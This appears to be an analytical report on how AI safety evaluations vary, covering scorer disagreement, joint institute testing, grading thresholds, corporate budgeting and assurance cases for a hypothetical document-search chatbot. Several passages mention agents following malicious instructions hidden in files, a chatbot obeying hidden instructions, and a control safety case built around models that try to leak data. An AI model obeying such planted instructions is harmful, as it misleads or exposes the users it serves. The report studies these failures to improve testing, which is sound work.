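| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer | About 45% |
| HarmEval | Ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that violates policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

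A company could therefore report that either 97% or 12% of the same answers were unsafe, depending on the scorer. Across the study, changing the scorer usually affected the results more than changing the prompts did, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this finding only suggestive because they tested so few models.

The rankings varied less at the top and bottom. Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest models, and two models whose refusals had been removed always ranked among the four least safe. In the middle, the rank of a model adapted for finance varied over nine places. The three models with the least stable rankings had all been adapted to a particular field, which matters for companies that adapt models to their industry.

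Agreement between the benchmarks also varied by type of harm. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud and 0.85 for adult content, but only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence and 0.29 for privacy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by name, so "privacy" prompts in two benchmarks may cover different problems. A customer who receives a privacy score cannot tell which problems it covers unless the supplier attaches the prompts and the scoring rules.

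This is probably the best study of agreement so far, but it covers a small set of open models answering text prompts. The insurer can't use it to estimate how often two competent laboratories would disagree about a finished assistant. It does show that taking definitions from the same source doesn't guarantee similar results.

The format of a question can also affect safety scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that making the same questions multiple choice rather than open-ended changed scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points. It also estimated the overall reliability of such scores at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the uncertainty range, from 0 to 0.88, is too wide to show whether they are reliable.

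### What the government institutes found together

Government institutes have tested the same models together to find out which testing choices affect the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a late 2024 pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave one model the same school mathematics problems. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. The institutes compared their code and logs and traced the differences to how they extracted the model's answers and limited the length of those answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On a reading test, for which the institutes wrote different prompts, scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%.

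The second exercise tested two models in ten languages on five types of harm. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers. Across the languages, the most common reason for disagreement was that the judge accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content.

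*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested AI agents. Participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the United States did not take part and reports finding no later published exercise.

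Singapore led the work on leaks of sensitive information and fraud. Two unnamed models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, and some hid a malicious instruction in a file. Others were innocent but risky, such as posting a set of tweets when one of them contained a password. Human annotators and two other AI models judged everything the agents did, including their reasoning and tool use. According to the human annotators, the larger model passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one about 14% to 35%.

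The verdict could depend on the judge. The AI judges disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. Sometimes an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The humans failed it for partly complying, while some AI judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished the task. The human annotators also disagreed with each other, for instance over whether an agent may send a doctor personal data without anonymising it.

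These pass rates mix safety with competence, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or couldn't work the tools. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English ended in such execution failures. In Farsi, incompetence could make an agent look safer. The smaller model scored 8 points higher on leaks in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian team attributed this to its weaker ability to follow the hidden instructions. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

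The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the network's cybersecurity tests. Britain led the work. Two open models attempted hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, normally ten times each, while the institutes varied one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect on the success rate, and doubling the limit on how much text a model could use had almost none.

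The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the ordinary prompt, one model solved about 68% of the tasks in InterCode and 11% of those in Cybench, although both test hacking skill. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also worsened the performance of one of the two models. Seah and colleagues identify that model as Model E in their analysis but as Model F in their key findings.

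Some failures came from the test itself. One InterCode task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In a test of dangerous abilities, a fault like this makes a model look safer than it is.

The exercise can't show how often the institutes would independently reach opposite verdicts, because Singapore ran the main leakage and fraud tests for everyone. It was also meant to improve methods rather than judge the models. The network has since published advice on some of these choices in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026).

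Published results for leading models are hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and examined the public evidence on ten models. It found no protocol covering several dimensions of safety that testers had applied consistently to all ten. Organisations simulated different attacks, allowed different numbers of attempts and used different judges.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a result. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Two developers with equally vulnerable models could therefore report success rates of 1% and 63% if one measures success per attempt and the other per 100 attempts.

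### Different pass marks for the same result

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes a benchmark that grades AI systems. *AILuminate* (2025) explains that version 1.0 divides the percentage of a system's answers that break the benchmark's rules by the percentage for a reference system. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", one from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor". Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, which is that less than 0.1% of answers break the rules.

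Suppose a chatbot breaks the rules in 12 of 1,000 answers, or 1.2%. If the reference system breaks them in 3% of its answers, the ratio is 0.4 and the chatbot is graded "Very Good". If the reference system's rate is 0.6%, the ratio is 2 and the same chatbot is graded "Fair". The grade is useful for comparing products, but a bank would still have to decide whether it can accept 12 bad answers in 1,000.

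Testers also have to decide how to count unclear answers. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which found that safety test suites rank small language models inconsistently, considers several ways to read a score of 0.5, halfway between safe and harmful. Suppose a judge rates 70 answers safe, 10 harmful and 20 unclear. The system scores 70% for safety if unclear answers count as harmful, 90% if they count as safe and 87.5% if the tester leaves them out. With a pass mark of 85%, the system fails only if unclear answers count as harmful.

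### How weights can reverse a ranking

A company that combines several risks into one score also has to decide how much each risk counts. Suppose an insurer and a school are choosing between two models, Lark and Heron. Both accept the same test results, in which 100 is best, and both require an overall score of 82. The insurer gives privacy 70% of the weight because it handles medical records, while the school gives privacy and harmful content equal weight.

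| | Lark | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 90 | 75 |
| Harmful content | 70 | 95 |
| School: 50% privacy, 50% content | 80, fails | 85, passes |
| Insurer: 70% privacy, 30% content | 84, passes | 81, fails |

If w is the weight on privacy, Lark scores 70 + 20w and Heron scores 95 − 20w. The two scores are equal at w = 0.625, so Lark scores higher when privacy gets more than 62.5% of the weight. If one model were better on both risks, it would rank first under any weights.

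Each buyer can defend its choice only if it publishes the weights and the separate scores. Ulurmak and Kurban advise against merging capability, robustness and governance into one safety score. Their advice applies here too, because Lark's combined score of 84 doesn't show its weak result on harmful content. The buyers could instead set a minimum for each risk. If both required at least 80 on privacy and 80 on harmful content, neither model would pass.

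## Why is it hard to explain inside a company that evaluation is needed?

Somebody has to pay for the tests before anyone can argue about weights and pass marks. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, task force members said this is difficult partly because the departments that promote AI and those that control risk struggle to agree on responsibility, authority, budgets and priorities. The institute doesn't describe a specific funding request, so the example below is invented.

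### One request, four departments

A company in Osaka is about to launch a chatbot that reads patients' prescription records and answers questions about doses. An engineer asks for ¥8 million to run an "AI safety evaluation".

The product team replies that it has already tested the assistant and that nearly all the answers were relevant. Whether this was a safety test depends on what the company means by safety. An example in *WG2 2025年度 課題対策事例集* (2026), a casebook from AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブ, a Japanese initiative on AI quality, illustrates this. Asei Sugiyama of Citadel AI made it up using real model output. A user asks a financial company's chatbot, supposedly for a manga, how a character might get around the limits on tax-free investment accounts, and the chatbot suggests using relatives' names. An AI judge that checked only for relevance gave the answer full marks, and a product manager who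 saw only that result could truthfully say that the chatbot had passed. When Sugiyama gave the judge the account rules and told it that hinting at ways around them was unacceptable, it gave the same answer zero.

The risk team agrees that a wrong dose is a safety problem. But it considers leaked prescriptions a matter for the data protection officer, who has already approved a privacy assessment, so it supports only half of the request. The security team has money for simulated attacks and is willing to test whether an outsider can extract the records. But the company, like many others, treats safety and security as separate subjects, and the security team sends the request back because it has "safety" in its title.

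Management therefore receives a proposal that one department considers unnecessary, another partly supports, and another has sent back. No department has rejected it, but the managers ask for a clearer version, which leaves less time for the evaluation before launch.

Another company might send the request to a different department. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes a 2025 survey of business leaders that the institute ran with the consultancy McKinsey. Information security had primary responsibility for AI governance at 21% of organisations, risk and compliance at 19%, dedicated AI governance staff at 17%, and data and analytics at 13%. No department had primary responsibility at 5% of organisations.

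The unclear term may not be the real reason anyone stalls. A product manager who fears a late launch has a motive to call the earlier test sufficient, and a vague definition makes that easy. With a better definition, the manager would lose that excuse but still have the motive, and the engineer still wouldn't know everything the evaluation will check. Sugiyama points out that even experts change their criteria as they assess answers, so a company may have to spend some of the money before it can say exactly what the rest is for.

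### Paying for an accident that doesn't happen

Task force members said that safety spending is hard to present as a short-term gain because its result is an accident that did not occur. They also said that accepting some risk looks more rational than paying for tests when a company has not seen an accident in or near its own business.

Managers can learn little from their own experience about whether evaluation prevents accidents. Suppose the medicine assistant has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and regular evaluation halves it. The company has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of going ten years without a serious accident if it doesn't evaluate, and about a 95% chance if it does. After ten such years, the managers still wouldn't know whether the money spent on evaluation had achieved anything. Most companies also have no AI incident of their own to learn from. In the surveys by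 Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported one in 2025, the same share as in 2024.

Responsibility is also spread across several suppliers. The medicine assistant might combine one company's model, another's cloud service, some open-source software and the work of a systems integrator. Members of the task force said that a company in this position can't tell which extra tests and safeguards are its own responsibility, so it tends to put off investing in them. This is partly a problem of definition, since the company has to decide where its own system begins. The other difficulties on the task force's list would probably remain even if everyone agreed on the terms.

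If a risk team responds with a stricter approval process that takes months, staff may start using public chatbots on their own accounts, a practice known as shadow AI. The company then carries the risk without an evaluation, and may not know which tools its staff are using.

The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore wants companies to design safety work as an "accelerator" rather than a brake. It suggests matching the depth of an evaluation to the risk of the use, separating a few compulsory checks from recommended ones, and using tools to save labour. It also suggests linking evaluation to contract terms, such as a promise to repeat the tests after an update, which would give a finance director a commercial reason to pay for it. In a July 2025 paper, the institute had already argued for "offensive safety" (攻めのセーフティ), the idea that a company with a reasonable way of keeping risk acceptable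 can avoid excessive precautions and adopt AI faster.

For the medicine assistant, that could mean counting a month's extra profit if the evaluation allows an earlier launch. But an evaluation that finds serious faults will delay the launch, and the evidence on speed is mixed. In the Stanford HAI survey, 19% of organisations said their responsible AI policies got products to market faster, and 16% said slower. A quarter reported fewer incidents. These are the organisations' own impressions, and the survey had no comparison group.

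### How the definition can decide the budget

The finance director asks how much loss the ¥8 million would prevent. Suppose the evaluation and the repairs that follow halve the expected loss over the period the evaluation covers.

| | Safety covers only physical harm | Safety also covers privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful dose: 1% chance of a ¥1 billion loss | ¥10 million | ¥10 million |
| Leaked records: 2% chance of a ¥500 million loss | Not counted | ¥10 million |
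| Expected loss | ¥10 million | ¥20 million |
| Saving if the evaluation halves it | ¥5 million | ¥10 million |
| Cost of the evaluation | ¥8 million | ¥8 million |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve |

The product, the test and the dangers are the same in both columns, so the different conclusions come from the definition. The narrow definition is plausible because it resembles the one in product safety standards. But it would leave many companies with almost no safety risks to count. Only 7% of organisations in the Stanford HAI survey considered physical safety a relevant AI risk, compared with 54% for personal privacy.

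A careful finance director would object that a leak costs ¥500 million whatever anyone calls it. That is correct, so a company could list the losses without using the word "safety". Two anonymous companies in the casebook from AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブ do roughly this. Company B grades each risk from 0 to IV for harm to people, economic damage and violations of rights. A death, a loss that threatens the company's survival, and a breach of privacy that society would probably not accept all get the highest grade. Company C considers harm to people, economic loss, unfairness and privacy violations, and plots how severe each would be against how often it might happen. It uses numbers where possible so that the result depends less on who does the rating. Both companies' assessments would include the leaked prescriptions.

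Mitsubishi Electric, also in the casebook, tries to get its departments to look at the same risks. It collected the types of risk named in various guidelines into one table, and staff add concerns to it as they notice them. Product safety and security specialists still do assessments in their own ways, and the approach doesn't require everyone to agree first on what safety means. The company doesn't report whether this has led to more evaluations or fewer accidents.

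Even after the company agrees on what to count, the finance director's numbers are still doubtful. For the ¥8 million to pay off, the evaluation has to prevent 80% of the expected loss under the narrow definition and 40% under the broad one. If it prevented only 30%, the company should refuse in both cases. Hardly anyone could tell whether the chance of a harmful dose is 1% or 2% for a product that hasn't launched yet, but at 2% even the narrow calculation would show a saving of ¥10 million, and the company should approve.

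The ¥8 million may also be only the initial cost. Task force members said companies often lack the staff and money to keep repeating the cycle of collecting information on new attacks, building test data, running tests, making repairs and testing again. Checking the assistant's answers after launch adds to the cost. Sugiyama calculates that if each AI judgement takes ten seconds, a single AI judge running continuously can check about 8,640 answers a day, while a large company can log tens of thousands of uses a day. Having an AI judge check every answer could double what the company pays for AI, so Sugiyama recommends using cheap filters first.

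The company's decision also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose half of the damage in the table falls on patients, who are never compensated. Under the broad definition, the company's own expected loss is then ¥10 million rather than ¥20 million, and the evaluation saves it ¥5 million, so it refuses to pay. It also refuses under the narrow definition, but here the cause is a weak incentive, and an observer could not tell the two cases apart from the refusal alone.

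### What companies name as obstacles

Two surveys published in 2025 and 2026 asked organisations what holds back AI governance or responsible AI in general, but neither asked specifically about safety evaluation. Stanford HAI and McKinsey asked business leaders in several regions, though not in China, about the main obstacles to putting responsible AI measures into practice. Stanford HAI's chapter on the results doesn't give the number of respondents. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) comes from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. It draws on answers IAPP collected in spring 2024 from more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories about the challenges of delivering AI governance.

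| Obstacle | Business leaders, 2025 | IAPP respondents, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge or understanding | 59% | 49% for AI itself; 49% for compliance obligations |
| Unclear expectations | Not offered | 39% |
| Budget | 48% (includes other resources) | 32% |
| Shortage of qualified staff | No separate option | 31% |
| Regulation | 41% (uncertainty) | 22% (unable to keep up with changes) |
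| Lack of support from the top | 14% (executives) | 10% (board) |
| No legal duty | Not offered | Not offered |

In the IAPP survey, unclear expectations rank below a lack of understanding but above both budget and a shortage of qualified staff. The option's full wording, that organisational AI expectations "are not clearly defined/followed up on", refers to a company's own expectations, not official standards. Respondents could also have chosen it if their managers had set clear rules and then ignored them. In the survey of business leaders, the closest option is regulatory uncertainty, which ranks below both knowledge and budget. But a company can be unsure whether a law will apply to it and still be clear about what safety means. Neither survey's options allow a comparison between unclear standards and the lack of a legal duty.

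The IAPP respondents' answers about reporting are more relevant to the Osaka company's problem. When asked what makes it hard to report on AI governance, 61% chose the lack of tangible metrics, 44% the lack of a clear mandate, and 43% a poorly defined scope and objective. A shared definition could help with scope, but it wouldn't provide a metric, and a mandate has to come from management.

Writing more policies doesn't seem to remove these obstacles either. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of organisations in the Stanford HAI surveys with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%, while the share that named gaps in knowledge and training as an obstacle rose from 51% to 59%. Companies may notice these gaps only when they try to follow a policy.

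### Vocabulary or incentives?

The rival explanation is that companies understand what an evaluation is for but gain too little from paying for one. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), a survey sponsored by the Australian government, offers some support for this. In April and May 2025, it surveyed 418 people with influence over AI strategy at organisations that had at least 20 employees and were using or introducing AI. Although 94% of the organisations had AI standards or guidelines in place, only 34% regularly carried out rigorous testing, 33% conducted safety risk assessments, and 21% had checked suppliers' performance claims. A lack of documents to cite therefore can't be the main reason so few of them tested.

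The same figures also fit the other explanation. Respondents could select several standards, and the organisations that had any selected about two on average, so some may have had trouble deciding which to follow. Others may have thought they were already doing enough: 54% rated their organisation's performance on testing at 8 or more out of 10, but a much smaller share tested regularly. An engineer who asks these managers for ¥8 million has to convince them that there is a gap in their testing.

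Low percentages for lack of support at the top are weak evidence against the incentives explanation, because board members can support AI governance in principle without approving a particular budget. IAPP's *Navigate Digital Risk Index 2026* (2026), which covers all digital governance and not only AI, gives figures of 20% for the risk of too little budget and resources, 18% for the risk that businesses make governance a lower priority, and 24% for a shift in politics and policy away from governance and compliance. If laws and enforcement weaken, so does the case for spending money on governance inside a company, however clear its definitions are.

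None of these surveys can distinguish between the two explanations. They record which obstacles people chose, often several at once, and "budget constraints" could mean that a finance director left privacy out of the calculation, or counted everything and still found the saving too small. Vocabulary is unlikely to be the whole problem, since lack of knowledge and lack of money rank high in both lists. Incentives probably matter more than definitions for whether a company funds evaluation, although a definition can change that decision when the costs and benefits are close. Definitions probably matter more for what the company then tests.

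In the Stanford HAI survey, 60% of organisations said that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation influenced their decisions on responsible AI, while 33% named NIST's voluntary framework. The difference may be due to the regulation's legal force, but the regulation also defines personal data, states what companies must do with it and requires some of them to appoint a data protection officer. It therefore gives companies a reason to spend, a definition and a person to send the request to, and the survey can't show which of these has the most effect.

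## What would show outsiders that an evaluation was sufficient?

Once a company has paid for an evaluation, customers and auditors will ask whether it was enough. Task force members told the Japan AI Safety Institute that nobody has settled how much testing a company must do to meet its duty to explain itself. A hypothetical case shows what outsiders may ask for and how much of it test results can provide.

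A software company in Nagoya sells a chatbot that answers office workers' questions by searching their employer's documents. If a worker asks how much parental leave their employer allows, the chatbot finds the personnel rules, writes an answer and links to the page. It runs on another developer's language model and can't send email, change files or browse the web. The software company has tested version 3.2 with J-AISI's open-source tool, using all 258 preset questions and the 92-item checklist.

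Three outsiders want proof that the chatbot is safe. A manufacturer in Ohio asks for evidence under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an insurer in the Netherlands asks about the EU AI Act, and an auditor is checking the chatbot's maker against ISO/IEC 42001.

### One set of results for three readers

The maker sends all three the same ten scores, one for each of the Japan AI Safety Institute's (J-AISI's) headings. The tool calculates them from the automated answers and the checklist, using weights J-AISI fixed in advance. It has no absolute pass mark, because the level of safety a system needs depends on its use. J-AISI intends the scores mainly for comparing one system before and after a change. The maker can say that the system's privacy score rose from 71 to 84 when it added a filter, but J-AISI's method gives it no grounds for calling 84 safe.

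| Who asks | What the results cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio manufacturer (NIST) | Measurements of false information, privacy, harmful output and other risks | How much risk the maker accepts, and how the chatbot behaves with the manufacturer's documents |
| Dutch insurer (EU AI Act) | Some evidence on robustness and security | Whether the insurer's use is high-risk, and which thresholds the maker set before testing |
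| Auditor (ISO/IEC 42001) | Proof that somebody ran a test and filled in a checklist | Who approved the release, on what rule, and what happened to the faults |

The insurer has to start with how it plans to use the system. Answering questions about leave normally isn't a high-risk use, but comparing employees for promotion could be, and testing the system can't show which of these the insurer's managers will do. The auditor is interested in the procedure, so they may find a poor score followed by a documented repair more convincing than a good score that nobody can explain.

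None of the three learns how well the chatbot handles company documents, because J-AISI wrote its questions for general use. The maker can import its own questions into the tool but has to write them first. Taguchi and Itoh (2025), in *Proposal of Test Perspectives to Ensure the Safety of Systems Using Generative AI*, noted that generative AI safety already had benchmarks and frameworks but no comprehensive set of viewpoints for writing test cases. Their employers, Ricoh IT Solutions and Mitsubishi Electric, are large enough to develop such a set themselves, but a small software company may not be.

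### The task force's obstacles in practice

The maker can connect the tool to either the bare language model or the complete chatbot, and the two reports would look alike. Only the second would involve the document search, which needs documents to search, so the maker invents a company with 2,000 documents, 400 of which only certain accounts may open. This is a reasonable test, but a customer with ten years of badly filed documents will be using a different system from the one in the report.

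The maker also has to decide which records to keep. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists the model version, prompts, data, settings and logs, along with the reason for each verdict. Task force members said that storing and reviewing these records is expensive, and they asked the institute to distinguish the records a company must have from those that are only desirable.

When a chatbot that searches documents gives a wrong answer, the question and answer alone aren't enough to find the cause. If it says ten days of leave instead of twenty, it may have found an old rule or misread the current one. In the casebook from AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブ, Sugiyama describes the usual solution, a "trace" that also records the steps in between, such as which documents the system retrieved. But a trace can contain information that users didn't intend the developers to see, such as a colleague's medical certificate.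 The developers could keep full traces of their tests, where every document is invented, and record only document numbers in live use.

The chatbot's answers also vary between runs. Suppose one question makes it reveal a restricted document once in 20 attempts. A single run will miss this 95% of the time. Ten runs have about a 40% chance of catching it (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and it takes 59 runs to reach 95%. Asking all 258 questions 59 times would produce 15,222 answers. At ten seconds per judgement, a single AI judge would need about 42 hours, which is practical before a major release but probably not after every small change.

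Judges can also disagree. Suppose the tool's AI judge passes all 258 answers, while a second AI judge fails seven of them. The maker could report 100% or 97.3%, depending on the judge. It would be better for a person to read the seven disputed answers and a random sample of the others, since both judges may overlook the same kind of fault. Task force members suggested using several judges for this reason, and wanted the tool to show the reasons for its verdicts.

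Some members wanted results measured against a fixed threshold, so that they could explain them inside and outside the company. The Japan AI Safety Institute treats this as a medium- to long-term question, because somebody would have to justify the threshold and society would have to accept it. Members also proposed separating faults that no system may have from those whose importance depends on the use. The current tool doesn't let users change the weights of its preset questions, so an average can hide a bad result on something vital to one customer.

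Several outside experts told the task force that the unclear boundary between a minimum and a desirable level of safety slows companies down. They didn't ask for one pass mark for everything. The institute concluded from the interviews that it could set out target levels for particular uses, and rank risks by whether they lead to legal liability, damage a company's reputation or only fall short of good practice.

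### What a perfect score would prove

Suppose the person who reads the seven disputed answers finds nothing wrong with them, so the chatbot has no failures in 258 questions. It might still fail fairly often. If p is the probability of failure on each question and the questions are independent, the probability of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)²⁵⁸. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one for which this probability is 5%:

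(1 − p)²⁵⁸ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/258) ≈ 1.15%

Even with the perfect score, a customer whose staff have 10,000 conversations with the chatbot could therefore see as many as 115 failures. The upper limit for a single heading is much higher. J-AISI's report doesn't list the number of questions under each of the ten headings, but the average is about 26. With no failures in 26 questions, the upper limit is about 11%, or 1,100 failures in 10,000 conversations. The maker can't use such a result to tell the Dutch insurer that privacy failures are rare.

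These are upper limits, not estimates, and the true rate may be close to zero. More trials bring the limit down, but slowly:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 conversations, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 10.9% | 1,088 |
| 258 | 1.15% | 115 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The judge's mistakes raise the upper limit on the failure rate again. If the judge detects only half of all bad answers, a perfect score on 258 questions is compatible with a failure rate as high as 2.3%. Running the same questions ten times doesn't produce 2,580 independent trials, because the repeats only give more information about those 258 questions.

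The calculation also assumes that the questions are a random sample of the ones people will ask, but J-AISI chose them to cover its ten headings. Many are probably harder than an ordinary question about leave, in which case the chatbot would fail less often in real use than in the test. But none of them concerns the customer's documents, and the chatbot may fail more often on questions that do. The score doesn't show which effect is larger, so 1.15% isn't a valid upper limit on the failure rate for any customer. It shows only that 258 questions would be too few to demonstrate a low failure rate even if the calculation's assumptions held.

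The questions are also public, so a maker can adjust its chatbot until it passes them, perhaps without meaning to cheat. The task force listed such contamination as a problem to solve. It also noted that fixed questions can miss unforeseen risks, and single questions can miss attacks spread over a conversation.

There is a deeper objection to treating failures like coin tosses. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that engineers can measure failure rates for hardware because parts break at random, whereas software fails because of its design. If the Nagoya chatbot always misreads tables, a customer whose rules are in plain paragraphs will never notice, but one whose leave entitlements are in a table will get a wrong answer every time. An average failure rate would not describe either customer's experience. The maker needs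 to find out about the problem with tables, and testing the chatbot on a larger number of general questions may not reveal it.

### A stated purpose and a bounded use

The maker can't remove this uncertainty, but it can tell outsiders what it was trying to find out and why it stopped testing where it did. It should first state the purpose and basis of the evaluation, preferably in writing before the tests begin. For the chatbot, two sentences would be enough: "We tested version 3.2 to decide whether to release it to customers' office staff. We used J-AISI's tool as released in September 2025, the March 2025 edition of its guide, and our own limits for leaks and wrong answers."

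The dates matter because J-AISI has since revised the guide. The auditor can also find the answer to their question about the release rule in the statement, but not in the scores alone.

Next, the maker has to say which uses the evaluation covers. Khlaaf proposes borrowing a concept from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions a system is designed to work in. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so its developer states which roads and weather it is designed for. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not "vehicles" in general. According to Khlaaf, assessors have often examined AI systems without such limits, which makes the work unmanageable because there are so many possible uses.

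Khlaaf's version for AI has five categories. This is how the maker might fill them in:

| Category | Within the evaluated use | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Questions about an employer's written rules, in Japanese or English | Decisions on hiring, promotion or pay; medical or legal advice |
| Users | Employees with their own accounts | The public; shared accounts |
| Routes in and out ("vector") | Typed questions, indexed documents, written answers | Email, web pages, other AI systems |
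| Protected characteristics | Rules on matters such as pregnancy, disability and age | Guesses about a named colleague's health or religion |
| Assets | Rules and manuals, and restricted files that the search must not expose | The payroll database, which the chatbot can't reach |

Assessors then go through the categories, including those that don't look risky, and record each hazard with its cause, trigger and likely effect. In one of Khlaaf's examples, an AI system for detecting skin cancer was trained on too few images of darker skin, so it could miss cancers in patients with darker skin. An entry for the chatbot might read: "The index still contains a withdrawn rule; an employee asks about leave; the employee takes too little." J-AISI's general questions probably wouldn't reveal this hazard, but the maker can now write a question that will.

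The Dutch insurer benefits most from this description, because it excludes promotion decisions from the evaluated use. If the insurer's managers want to use the chatbot for promotions, they know they need another assessment.

People can still use a service outside its written boundary. Sugiyama notes that a service that accepts any text can't prevent this, and recommends checking in operation whether people keep to the intended use. The maker could count how many questions fall outside the table each month and tell its customers. The boundary helps the maker decide where to look for faults, but not how many are acceptable. Khlaaf calculates risk from the probability and severity of a hazard, but treats estimating probabilities for AI systems as an open problem.

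### An assurance case for the chatbot

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and states the assumptions. When the claim is about safety, people usually call the argument a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers have recently begun to adapt the idea.

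*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a developer could use: the AI is unable to do serious harm, outside controls would stop it, it could do harm but can be trusted not to, or a credible AI adviser judges it safe. The first two suit an office chatbot. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument of the second kind for an imaginary AI agent that works inside an AI company and must not leak confidential data. In the sketch, testers deliberately build models that try to leak the data. The argument depends on whether the testers tried hard enough, whether the controls work as well in real use as in the test, and whether the developer was cautious in using the test results to predict real use. Google's and OpenAI's work on safety cases also concerns frontier models, but the method is simple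 enough for a smaller product.

The maker's top-level claim could be that version 3.2 is acceptable for answering employees' questions about their employer's written rules, within the limits in the table above. The maker would then have to support four narrower claims. All the numbers here are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees can't use the chatbot to read files they may not open | The search checks permissions before the model receives any text; 1,000 attempts on restricted files retrieved none | The customer has set its permissions correctly | A salary list in a shared folder is open to everyone |
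| At most 0.5% of answers contradict the documents | Two people checked 3,000 questions drawn at random from a trial at four companies and found six wrong answers | Other customers ask similar questions and have similar documents | Rules in scanned tables were rare in the trial |
| A hidden instruction in a document can't send data out | The chatbot has no email or web access, and its display blocks outside links and images | Nobody connects further tools | The chatbot obeyed 9 of 200 hidden instructions, which could make an answer misleading |
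| The results still apply after an update | The maker repeats the tests when the model changes; records of the last two repeats | The model's developer announces changes | An unannounced change could go unnoticed for up to a week, until the next routine check |

J-AISI's scores don't appear in the table, and they don't bear directly on any of the four claims above. The maker can still attach them as evidence about harmful output and other general risks, and would then add a claim for those risks.

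The two claims need different kinds of evidence. The design should prevent this type of leak altogether, so the 1,000 attempts only check that the engineers built what they had designed. Nothing in the design rules out wrong answers, so the maker has to estimate how often they occur. Six errors in 3,000 answers is 0.2%, and the 95% upper limit is about 0.4%, which is below the 0.5% that the maker set in advance. The questions were randomly sampled from real use, so the limit applies to such use, at least at the four companies in the trial. At two minutes per answer, each checker would spend 100 hours checking all 3,000.

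With this document, the Ohio manufacturer can compare the risk the maker accepts with its own tolerance, and the auditor can compare the date of the 0.5% limit with the date of the test. Both can still disagree with the maker. The manufacturer might want a limit of 0.1%, or point out that half of its own rules are in scanned tables. But the two companies could resolve a disagreement about a number or a missing test with another week's work.

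### Objections to assurance cases

People who write assurance cases normally want them to be accepted. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She preferred analysis that starts from how a system could cause harm.

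The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and the work became a paperwork exercise. An AI company could easily make the same assumption about a chatbot that has run for two years without a complaint.

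The maker could reduce this danger by asking someone outside the project to write the strongest case against release and attaching it to the document. J-AISI's guide already accepts that evaluation by experts who didn't build the system can be useful in some cases. But the outsider would depend on the maker for access and payment, so this is only a partial solution.

A tidy table can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. If the chatbot's four claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%. Nobody knows whether 95% is the right figure for any of them. Khlaaf's doubts about measuring failure rates apply to an assurance case as much as to a score. Khlaaf also warns that claims of compliance in the language of established safety engineering can give a false sense of safety. An assurance case also can't include a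 gap that nobody has thought of.

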